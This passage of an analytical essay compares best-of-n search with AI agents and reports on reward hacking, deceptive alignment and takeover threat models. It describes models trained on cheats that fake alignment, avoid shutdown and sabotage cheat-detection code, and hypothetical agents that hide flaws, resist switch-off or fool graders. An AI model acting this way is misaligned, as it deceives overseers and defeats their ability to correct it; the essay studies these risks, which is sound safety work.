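If only the best of k answers counts, the developer can train the model to maximize the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A small rise in the success rate p on a problem raises that chance by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much, so this training gives extra weight to problems the model rarely solves and almost none to those it nearly always solves. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains the weighting. Training credits a correct answer in proportion to the chance that k − 1 other attempts would all fail, because the answer adds nothing if another attempt succeeds.

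In *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), Walder and Karkhanis extend the idea to continuous scores. A developer can keep an existing training algorithm and transform the scores of each batch before the update. For example, if four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 10, and k is 2, each answer's credit is the average amount by which it raises the better score when paired with each of the others. The credits are 0, 0.33, 1 and 8. A poor answer receives no penalty, so training does not discourage risky attempts.

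These credits are never negative and average well above zero, which can make training unstable. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes credits with an expected value of zero. Optimizing for the best of several samples does not guarantee a better best result. Beck and colleagues also tried scoring each variant of their model by the best of eight programs, and this method still did not beat repeated sampling.

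The method fits convex payoffs well, but it also makes the filter's errors more dangerous. If the answer that scored 10 did so by exploiting such an error, it receives almost all the credit, and the next model will produce it more often.

### From o1-ioi to o3

The best-known case for relying on training comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which compares two systems on the IOI problems of 2024. The first, o1-ioi, used an elaborate search designed by people. It worked as follows:

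1. Divide each problem into its subtasks and draw 10,000 programs for each.
2. Run the programs on test inputs that the model wrote, and group those that give identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups with a learned score and the results of the tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

This system scored 213 points, while submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The candidates therefore already included much better programs that the filter had not selected.

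The second system, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used none of this machinery. It scored 396 with 50 submissions. During training, o3 had learned to do part of the filtering itself by checking its own work. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and compare its outputs with those of the fast one.

This is strong evidence that better training can replace a complicated hand-built filter. It doesn't show that training replaces sampling, because OpenAI still sampled 1,024 programs per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate. The generators also differed in ways other than their search methods, and OpenAI ran o3 on the problems after the contest.

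Later systems returned to elaborate selection. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) grouped and ranked many samples, and reached the gold-medal level with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. Ficek and colleagues then added feedback, in a system that draws up to 200 programs, submits 10 dissimilar ones, and uses the contest's scores to guide the next round, for up to five rounds.

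A larger model gained more from this search than the small one. Its lead on the 2025 problems was about 13 points with a single sample, 44 with the best of 200, and 34 after five rounds. Training and search seem to be complements here, as the earlier arithmetic on stronger generators suggested. In an unofficial run on the 2026 problems, under the contestants' limits on time and submissions, a specialized version of the larger model scored 535, while the best human scored 498.

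### Whether training can produce a generator that pursues the score

Generate-and-filter search is attractive in large part because the generator's goal is bounded, but training the generator might remove that bound. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that training a model to score well may produce one that is itself an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that rank highly on some objective represented inside it. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer.

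A model that faces many different tasks can't store a separate response to each, but a general ability to search for good plans may be a compact substitute. Training selects only on the model's behaviour, so any internal objective that produces high scores on the training tasks will survive, even if it leads to quite different behaviour on other tasks.

Hubinger and colleagues consider deception the most serious case. A model might have an objective that extends beyond the current task, understand that training will change it if it scores badly, and expect the threat of being changed to end one day. It would then have a reason to score well during training and pursue its own objective later.

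Training on what a flawed filter selects can favour a model that pursues the score. Suppose programs can cheat the tests on 5% of the training tasks. A model that tries to do each task as intended succeeds on 90% of them. An equally able model that looks for the highest score succeeds on 90% of the sound tasks and all of the flawed ones, for an average of 90.5%. Training slightly favours the second model, if one ever arises. Selecting among a fixed model's outputs can return the same exploits, but it doesn't change what the model tends to do.

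The standard example is natural selection. It favoured genes that spread, and it produced humans, who plan and pursue goals of their own. Many people use contraception, which works directly against the outcome that selection favoured. This shows that an optimizing process can produce optimizers with different goals, but the comparison with AI training is loose in several ways:

- Natural selection acts on genes, and much of what a person wants develops during life. Training adjusts the model's weights directly.
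- Natural selection has no designer. Developers choose the tasks, can inspect the model and can change the reward when they notice a problem.
- Evolution built brains from scratch over millions of years. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned from human writing and may need only a small adjustment.

These differences give developers more control, but it may not be enough. Unlike early humans, who knew nothing about natural selection, a language model can also learn about training and testing from the text it is trained on.

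Hubinger and colleagues suggest that placing the search in the surrounding program may reduce the pressure on training to produce search inside the model, which favours external filters. By this standard, o3's self-checking is a small step toward internal search, but it isn't evidence that o3 wants high scores for their own sake.

### Whether rewarded exploits spread to other misconduct

Experiments can test part of this worry by training models on exploits and then looking for other bad behaviour. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as meeting a grader's stated criterion with a poor answer. The models then cheated on new tasks and tended to choose graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, including attempts to avoid shutdown.

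The researchers supplied those examples, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a model that had read descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tests and trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

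The experiment gave the model unusual help in discovering the cheats, so it shows what can happen but not how often. When the training prompt was changed, as a remedy, to tell the model that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that the spread depends on what the model learns about its own character from being rewarded for forbidden behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation, that models learn a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task.

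Selection without training can find many of the exploits that training finds. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 real regulations without the amendments that had closed their loopholes, then asked a model for strategies that would score well under the rules, without asking for loopholes. With the same number of draws, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, and best-of-n sampling from the unchanged model found 54%. The model may have read about some of these loopholes beforehand. The experiment did not test whether finding loopholes led to other misconduct.

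Best-of-n search leaves the generator unchanged, so a developer can simply delete a bad candidate. A model trained on the filter's selections is harder to repair. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model ordinary safety training, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

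## Tasks that need an agent: long work and actions that cannot be undone

An agent takes actions one after another, and some of them change the world before a filter can reject them. Generate-and-filter search works only where people can finish and test candidates before using one. Much valuable work doesn't allow this, and the case for agents is strongest there.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization into selection and control. A selection process can produce any option in its search space, evaluate it, and try others before committing to one. Earlier attempts don't affect how good later options are, and only the final choice matters. Drug screening, best-of-n sampling and evolutionary search are selection processes.

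A control process can take only one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course using what its sensors detect and cannot fly the route again. Each decision affects both the outcome and the options that remain.

A system can rely more on selection when evaluating options takes fewer resources. If evaluation took none, the system could check every option and return the best. When evaluation is infeasible, the system has to rely entirely on control, which means committing to one option without comparing any.

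Selection and control also differ in which choices matter. Suppose a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. The machines never change, so the gambler can try any of them at any time, as in selection. But every pull wins or loses money, so the gambler has to balance learning about the machines against playing the one that looks best. Demski counts this as control because every choice matters, not just the last. Doctors who compare treatments on their own patients have the same problem.

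Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program can't take back a move on the board, so playing a game is control, but it chooses each move by selection, searching through many continuations in its model of the game. Demski is somewhat unsure about the distinction and suggests that selection and control may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. The distinction still helps to identify when generate-and-filter search can work.

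### Conditions for testing before use

Suppose a search makes and tests n candidates. Each one costs g to make and t to test, and testing it does an average harm of h. If W is the value of the winner when someone uses it, the search is worth

E[W] − n(g + t + h).

This is large only under four conditions:

- Candidates are cheap to make and test.
- The test predicts how well a candidate will do in use.
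- Testing does little harm.
- The winner still works when someone uses it.

In the earlier example with the doubling payoff, each of the nine draws after the first added about 6.6 to the payoff on average. If the resources used and harm done in making and testing a candidate outweigh that gain, drawing ten is worse than drawing one.

Actions that cannot be undone usually fail the third condition, because the only full test is to take the action, and h is then all the damage from a failed attempt. A reversible action can sometimes be tested by taking it, as when a company installs a software patch on 1% of its servers and removes it if something breaks.

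A changing world weakens the fourth condition just as an inaccurate test weakens the second. Suppose the score correlates at r with quality at the time of the test, and quality at that time correlates at k with quality in use. If all three are normally distributed and the two sources of error are independent, the highest-scoring of n candidates will on average be r·k·m(n) standard deviations above the mean in use, where m(n) is the normal maximum from the earlier tables. With r = 0.8 and k = 0.5, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates averages only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 under a perfect test in an unchanging world. Even a perfect test would raise the 1.3 only to 1.6.

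### Five tasks compared

| Task | Cost of a candidate | Test before use | Harm from testing | Whether the result lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proving a theorem | usually low | exact, if the formal statement is right | none | permanently |
| Finding a drug molecule | low in a computer, higher in a laboratory | good for binding, poor for effects in patients | little until human trials | usually, though microbes can evolve resistance |
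| Patching software | low | good on a copy of the system, but misses some bugs | none if the copy is isolated | until the surrounding code changes |
| Negotiating | low for drafts | a guess at the other side's response | a real offer is hard to withdraw | until the other side responds |
| Running a company | years of work | almost none | falls on staff, customers and investors | rarely |

Proofs meet all four conditions, and patches come close. Molecules meet them until human trials, where each test is slow, expensive and potentially harmful, so drug companies do most of their selection earlier, using tests that predict effects in people less reliably.

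A negotiator can draft 50 replies and send the best one, but choosing it requires predicting how the other side will react. The other side also learns from the offers it rejects, which changes the next round. Generate-and-filter search can produce each reply, but someone still has to direct the negotiation as a whole.

Nobody can run the same company 1,000 times and keep the best run, but investors can select among different companies, as the venture-capital firm in the earlier example did. They capture a convex payoff this way, even though each company needs someone to steer it. When companies fail, their staff and founders bear much of the loss.

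### The argument that agents beat tools

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could take the form of tools. A tool calculates which action would score best and displays the result, whereas an agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which does a generate-and-filter search by scoring several routes and showing the best one, then leaves the driving to the user.

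Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of them economic. People want results rather than advice, and a person who approves each step slows the system down. If human oversight takes half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Human oversight can also lower quality. In chess tournaments that allowed computer assistance, people at first improved on the program's choices, but from around 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games.

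Gwern's other reason is that agents learn and reason better, because they can choose their own data, computations and actions. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where some property changes, to within one part in 1,000. It needs about 1,000 measurements if they are evenly spaced, but only about 10 if it chooses each one after seeing the last result, because it can then halve the remaining range every time. Gwern makes a similar point about a robot arm learning to grip. Random movements would almost never produce a successful grip, so the robot must build on its best attempts.

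Another argument is that the best agent can never do worse than the best tool, and sometimes does better, because an agent can act as a tool by choosing to take no outside actions. Gwern adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The argument also compares only performance, so an agent that did slightly better on the task but far more damage elsewhere would still count as better.

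The economic case for using an agent depends heavily on how often a person has to step in. In a generate-and-filter search, people can wait until the end and review only the winner. If that review takes two hours after a 20-hour search, removing the review saves about 9% of the total time. Gwern's argument is much stronger for a trading system that acts every few microseconds, because people can't review each action in time.

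Learning is a good reason to use adaptive search, but adaptive search doesn't require an unbounded goal. AlphaEvolve chooses which programs to edit next, and ChemSTEP chooses which molecules to dock next. Demski observes that any clever search contains a controller that makes such choices, because each evaluation uses computing power and the search has to allocate it. The controller's goal is to find a good candidate quickly, and it has nothing left to do when the search ends.

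Gwern also points out that tools affect the world through the people who follow their advice. A navigation app might send thousands of drivers down the same street and cause a traffic jam. The route was the fastest when the app scored it, but it failed the fourth condition once they all took it.

### Long tasks and wanting

Soares (2023) makes a different argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A system succeeds at long tasks in a surprising world by returning to the same target whenever something goes wrong. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which describes what a system does and implies nothing about feelings. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense if it wins however its opponent plays.

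Persistence matters because a fixed plan can easily fail over a long project. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of a surprise that ruins a fixed plan. The plan survives to the end 12% of the time, and testing more plans beforehand doesn't help if the tests don't include the surprises. A system that recovers from four out of five surprises finishes 67% of the time. A planner can't easily write down every response in advance, because with ten possible developments at each step, a complete plan would have 10^20 branches.

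Soares adds that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it on or asked for. If the system is good at overcoming obstacles, it may then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Some evidence suggests that skills like persistence matter. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and measures them with simple artificial tests. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. The results are preliminary, and the correlation may only reflect that more capable models do better on both tests. The tests measure ability, so they don't settle what goals models have.

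One reply to Soares is that an agent's persistence can be limited to one task. The chess program pursues checkmate against every defence, but it does nothing after the game. An agent can likewise work through many obstacles to complete one repair or one proof, and then stop. The example of the enchanted broomstick shows that an achievable target isn't enough, and that the agent also needs a stopping rule, such as a deadline or a fixed budget. Under a convex payoff, the operator will often be tempted to extend that budget, since the next hour might produce the one result that matters.

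Tasks can also be long for different reasons. A 100-page proof is long because it has many steps, but the mathematics doesn't change while someone writes it. Running a company for ten years means responding to rivals, customers and regulators who keep doing unexpected things, and Soares's argument is about this kind of long task. Success at long proofs is therefore weaker evidence that a system wants things than success at running a company would be.

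The target can also lie outside the model. A person might ask a language model for a plan, try it, describe what went wrong and ask again. The person keeps the project directed at the target, and each request is a separate, bounded task. If a program replaces the person, the combined system wants something in Soares's sense, even if the model alone doesn't. Such a system may still be easier to oversee, because the target is written down where people can read and change it.

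A later review on the page of Soares's essay accepts that succeeding at long tasks goes together with wanting things, but lists three ways to avoid the danger. An agent's desire to act with integrity could be strong enough to override its other aims. People could build an agent's wants so that they never make betrayal look attractive in new situations. Or people could decline to build AIs that pursue long tasks on their own and keep humans in the loop, despite the economic pressure. The reviewer thinks all three are possible in principle and that each has plenty of difficulties.

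### When each candidate is the work of an agent

Running many agents on a task and keeping the best result also combines selection with control. Vesper, the evolutionary system described earlier, does this with coding agents that test and fix their own programs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes agents that design small proteins to bind to given targets. The agents had no control over the tests of their designs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested the proteins, and some of the strongest bound several times more tightly than the best published result.

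This arrangement changes the limits on harm. When a language model only writes text, a rejected candidate does nothing. An agent may delete files, send messages or attack a server while it works, and rejecting its final answer does not undo this. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing such damage, a search with 1,000 independent agents has a 9.5% chance of at least one incident, however good the filter is. In the formula above, this is harm from making candidates, which grows with n in the same way as harm from testing them.

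Isolation helps by keeping the agents' actions away from anything valuable. But if agents can message one another, a developer can't estimate the group's behaviour from tests of single agents, because one agent's bad idea may spread to the rest. The cap of n from best-of-n sampling no longer applies either, because it requires independent candidates.

### 10,000 agents and one theorem

In September 2026, OpenAI used a large group of agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

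The agents ran on an unreleased model and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on this problem.

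The agents worked together and people redirected them along the way, so this was not a best-of-10,000 search. Staff first assigned the agents several open problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents then solved one of the easier problems, about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI decided Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that succeeded. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

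Some of this direction served the same purpose as a score for partial progress. A proof is either complete or not, which gives a search little guidance, as in the earlier example of 20 parts that must all be right together. The easier Euler problem gave the agents an intermediate result to build on, and people recognized its importance.

Once the agents had a proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. During the 88 hours, the agents and staff judged which ideas were worth pursuing. They could make mistakes without the risk of accepting a false theorem, because the Lean check provided an exact filter at the end. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the prize problem, which Quanta Magazine calls the crucial part of checking left to humans.

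The search was expensive by most standards. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million. But candidates only have to be cheap relative to the value of the best one, and a company may be willing to spend millions on a famous theorem.

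Credit for the work is disputed. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released AI-assisted results on closely related problems. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the proof after learning about the pair's method, and that OpenAI denied the allegations. OpenAI says that rumours about the pair's work prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company recognizes the pair's priority on their version of the Euler problem. It says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

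### 950 agents and a DNA database

Anthropic's search that month involved less direction while it ran. The target was unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and the agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes the procedure:

1. Scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 one research brief.
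2. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it. Agents could also open new tasks.
3. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes and scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins.
4. They filed 19 reports for people to review.

The run lasted 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions. It took about 216 million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as the Navier–Stokes proof. An average session used about 227,000 tokens, so no single agent had to pursue the project for long. The brief and the growing task list kept the search focused.

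One agent made the main discovery during a digression. While reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that a conventional search sorts results by features chosen in advance, so it misses anomalies that those features don't capture. This supports Gwern's view that a system gains from choosing what to examine, though this agent chose within a bounded assignment.

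There is no exact filter for interesting biological discoveries. The reviewing agents could share the blind spots of the agents they checked, so the search depended on people to judge the 19 reports and on laboratory tests afterwards. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that cells produce separate short RNAs from the repeats, but they had not yet shown that the enzyme was active or determined what the system does. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Claude's contribution appears to have been connecting it with the repeats and a neighbouring gene.

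Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Mestre said Anthropic's finding matched it. A match alone doesn't show that the team's research influenced the search, since two groups can find the same thing separately.

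### Bounded tasks and unknown goals

Both searches produced rare results from bounded assignments. The theorem matters most for the argument about convex payoffs, because a nearly complete proof would have been worth far less than a complete one. Nobody had to tell the agents to maximize mathematical knowledge or keep working after the proof was done. But OpenAI needed many agents, a lot of communication and people who changed the plan, so the result is weaker evidence for simple best-of-n sampling.

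The agents' goals are harder to determine, because a model whose only goal is to finish its assignment would try to produce a good proof, and so would a model with a longer-term aim that success would serve. OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents, which limited both the harm they could do and the chance to see what they would do with more freedom. Neither search included a comparison with agents that had unbounded goals, so the results can't show whether such agents would have been faster or cheaper.

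Developers could learn more by changing the conditions around the task. They could cancel a search when it is close to success and see whether the agents resist, or leave computing power available after the proof is finished and see whether the agents use it. They could also put a known flaw in the proof checker and see whether the agents report it or exploit it.

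## Whether generate-and-filter is itself a maximizer

A best-of-n search returns the highest-scoring candidate on its list, so it fits SatisfIA's definition of a maximizer, at least over that list. Some AI safety researchers think that a maximizing agent is dangerous because its search is strong, and that a search without an agent is dangerous for the same reason.

### The argument that the danger lies in the search

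The argument has four premises:

1. Only a tiny share of possible plans would achieve a very hard task.
2. Most plans that would achieve it involve gathering resources and removing obstacles, usually in ways that are bad for people.
3. A search that selects plans only for success will therefore probably return a harmful one.
4. What a plan does when someone carries it out does not depend on how it was found.

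If all four are true, replacing a maximizing agent with a generator and a filter makes nobody safer.

Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, debated these ideas in online chats in September 2021. Yudkowsky illustrated the fourth premise by suggesting that people imagine a paperclip maximizer as a malfunctioning time machine instead of a mind. The machine emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. It has no thoughts or wishes, but if killing its builders leads to more paperclips, its outputs will kill them. The machine is an extreme case of generate-and-filter search, in which every possible future is a candidate and the filter never makes a mistake.

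*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, applies the argument to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Wentworth disputes the expectation that if someone asked an oracle for 100 plans to cure cancer, half would be reasonable. He argues that most possible plans fail, that most of the ones that work involve seeking power, and that most ways of seeking power are hostile to human values. The pursuit of a goal by any means can be described much more briefly than everything people value.

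MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes the claim most precisely. Suppose we draw a plan at random from all plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely, and we know only that it would achieve some superhuman feat, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a human brain. The essay predicts that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. A plan is likelier to succeed if it also seizes resources and eliminates threats, and people are both a resource and a possible threat.

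### How much depends on the generator

MIRI's random draw is also a generate-and-filter search, with a generator that favours short plans and a perfect test for success. Let a be the probability that one draw is a harmful plan that works, and b the probability that it is a harmless plan that works. A search that accepts the first working plan returns a harmful one with probability a/(a + b), however many draws it takes. The same formula limited searches with incomplete program tests. If premises 2 and 3 are both true, a is much larger than b.

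In a distribution that favours short plans, each extra bit of description halves a plan's probability. If the harmless plan takes 20 more bits to describe than the harmful one, only about one working plan in a million is harmless. Reading the plans carefully would not help much. The next table compares this generator with one that imitates human planners, assuming that 1% of the imitator's working plans are harmful and that reviewers miss one harmful plan in 1,000.

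| Generator | Harmful share of working plans | Harmful share after review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours short plans | 99.9999% | 99.9% |
| Imitates human planners | 1% | 0.001% |

The same filter and reviewers are useless with one generator and very effective with the other. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, makes a similar objection in a reply on the LessWrong page of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Pope points out that one can describe any method of producing plans as random sampling from some distribution, so the argument needs specific claims about the distribution that real systems have. Human plans do not look like random short plans, although a search process also produced humans. Models trained on human data pick up some human habits of thought.

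Another commenter answers that human plans have special features that come from biology and culture, which large neural networks lack. MIRI adds in its essay that a system can model humans without being like them, just as a weather model predicts clouds without being a cloud. We think Pope is right that the conclusion depends on the generator, but nobody has measured a and b for the kind of task that worries MIRI. Cohen and colleagues' result about ideal imitators is a reason not to assume that a is negligible. Such imitators give some weight to any behaviour that a short program can describe.

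The difficulty of the task also matters. Suppose a harmless plan has to solve several separate problems, and the generator solves each with probability 1/10. Suppose also that one draw in a million produces a plan that avoids these problems by taking control of whatever it needs.

| Problems to solve | Harmless working plans | Harmful share of working plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 draws | 0.1% |
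| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 99% |

The same generator goes from fairly safe to very dangerous as the task gets harder. This is a problem where payoffs are convex, because the most valuable tasks are often the hardest. But taking control is hard too. If it required solving nine problems of the same kind, only one draw in a billion would find a way to do it, and the harmful share for a task with eight problems would be 9% instead of 99%. So premise 3 depends on whether, for a given generator, doing the job honestly is harder than seizing the means to do it.

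### Chess, proofs and closed domains

Richard Ngo, the other party to the 2021 debate, makes a similar point in the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. Ngo replaces "cure cancer" in Wentworth's argument with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure, but its conclusion is false for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without seeking power. Wentworth therefore needs to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

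One answer in the comments is that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Ngo accepts this but asks why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at one ten times higher. Ngo guesses that the argument also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, a very hard but isolated problem about prime numbers.

The two sides were closer on mathematics than on other subjects. Yudkowsky thought that a system might become superhuman at formal proofs without being an agent, if an outer program directed the search. He considered science more dangerous, because a scientist has to model the real world and plan experiments that change it. He also doubted that proofs alone could accomplish the task he cared about most, which was preventing someone else from building a dangerous AI.

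A chess program is safe largely because of the format of its candidates. A list of legal moves contains no plan to drug the opponent, so the filter can't select one, however hard the program searches. A proof checker restricts its candidates in the same way. If the candidates were written plans for winning a match, one of them may well involve drugging the opponent. A commenter on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* suggests that scientific research could also resemble chess if developers selected its outputs for scientific value rather than for their effects on the world. This seems plausible for a molecule's predicted shape or an analysis of existing data, but less so for a research programme that needs money, staff and laboratories.

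Ngo also accepts that highly agentic systems would do many tasks better, but argues that a system doesn't need to be highly agentic to do them very well. Selecting for very good performance might therefore never produce a dangerous agent. Convex payoffs weaken this argument, since the best result can be worth far more than a very good one. The argument remains strong where less agentic systems have a natural advantage. For instance, evolution did little to prepare human brains for mathematics, so a system could be far better than people at it and still be much worse at gaining power.

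### One plan from two sources

Suppose a government wants cheap electricity and asks two systems for a plan. One is a maximizing agent, and the other is a sampler that draws 1,000 plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Both return the same 40-page document. Page 31 puts one control program in charge of every power station, and a fault in that program would black out the whole country.

Premise 4 is right that the blackout is equally bad in both cases if the government follows the plan. When Ngo asked about a planner that only writes plans down for people to read, Yudkowsky replied that a dangerous DNA sequence does not become safer when a person reads it and retypes it into an email to the laboratory.

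Suppose an official notices page 31 and rejects the plan. This ends the danger from the sampler, because its run is over and no part of it is still working to get the control program built. The agent remains a danger because it may still want its plan adopted. It could rewrite page 31 so that officials overlook the problem, approach another ministry, or try to stop anyone from switching it off.

The example separates two dangers that the argument about search treats as one:

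- A plan can be harmful in its content, so that anyone who carries it out does damage.
- A system can persist, which means that it keeps pursuing its goal after a setback, protects that goal from change and resists being stopped.

Filtering inert candidates, which do nothing until someone uses them, removes persistence from the search. It leaves harmful content in place, limited only by how often the generator produces it and how many candidates are drawn. Removing persistence also requires a generator with no aims that extend beyond a single call, and training the generator on the filter's choices may give it such aims.

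In the debate, Ngo drew a related distinction between a system that works out how to achieve a goal in a hypothetical situation and a system that chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. Yudkowsky accepted that the first kind would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce it. He added that a single line of code could turn the first kind into the second, by feeding it the real situation and executing its plans automatically.

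Leaving the line out is still a safeguard, but adding it takes almost no effort, and a company in a hurry may do so. People can also supply the persistence themselves, by rerunning a sampler until a plan passes review. If reviewers catch a harmful plan 90% of the time, one submission gets through 10% of the time. An agent that resubmits its plan after each rejection, for up to 20 submissions in all, gets it through 88% of the time if the reviews are independent. If every run of a sampler returns a harmful plan, an impatient official who runs it up to 20 times has the same 88% chance of getting one that passes.

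### Plans that fool their grader

A plan can also score well by misleading the people who judge it. Suppose a panel of experts reads each plan and estimates how much good it would do. Some 40-page texts would mislead or confuse the experts into giving a very high estimate. A search over every possible 40-page text would find one of these, because a deceptive plan can score higher than the best honest plan. The same problem arises for almost any method of judging plans, even for a simple goal such as planting flowers.

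This is the optimizer's curse at its strongest, and some alignment researchers conclude that developers should not build a system whose only aim is a high grade. Such a system has a reason to study the grader for weaknesses. Improving both the system and the grader may not help, since a more capable system also understands the improved grader better. For the same reason, although plans are usually easier to check than to produce, this may not hold when the producer is trying to deceive the checker.

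A sampler with a limited aim is much less likely to fool its graders than a maximizing agent is. Suppose one text in a trillion would fool the panel. A search with 1,000 draws has about a one in a billion chance of including such a text, while an agent that maximizes its grade and can predict the panel's judgments might write one on its first attempt. The sampler becomes as dangerous as the agent only if it draws an enormous number of candidates or its generator starts to aim at the grade. Many evolutionary systems push the generator partway toward that aim by asking it for a high score.

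### Plans that create agents

An inert candidate may stop being inert when someone uses it. A published proof does nothing, but a program runs, and a plan may include starting a system that makes its own decisions. *Tools want to become agents*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, argues that this will happen often. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else its owner has. Armstrong therefore expects the best plan for almost any goal to be some version of "turn me into an agent AI with that goal."

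A less obvious plan might copy the tool's software into an agent as one step among many, or get people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. In another version of the argument, someone asks a text model for ways to get many paperclips by tomorrow. The model outputs a short script that prompts a language model for strategies, turns each into code and runs them all. Running the script creates an agent, even though the model had no goal of becoming one. A user who reads the script and decides not to run it avoids this.

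A commenter on Armstrong's essay objects that an instruction can be finite, so a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop would disobey if it created an agent that makes paperclips forever. The reply is that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop limits the tool but not the plan, so the tool can obey and still suggest a plan that builds an agent.

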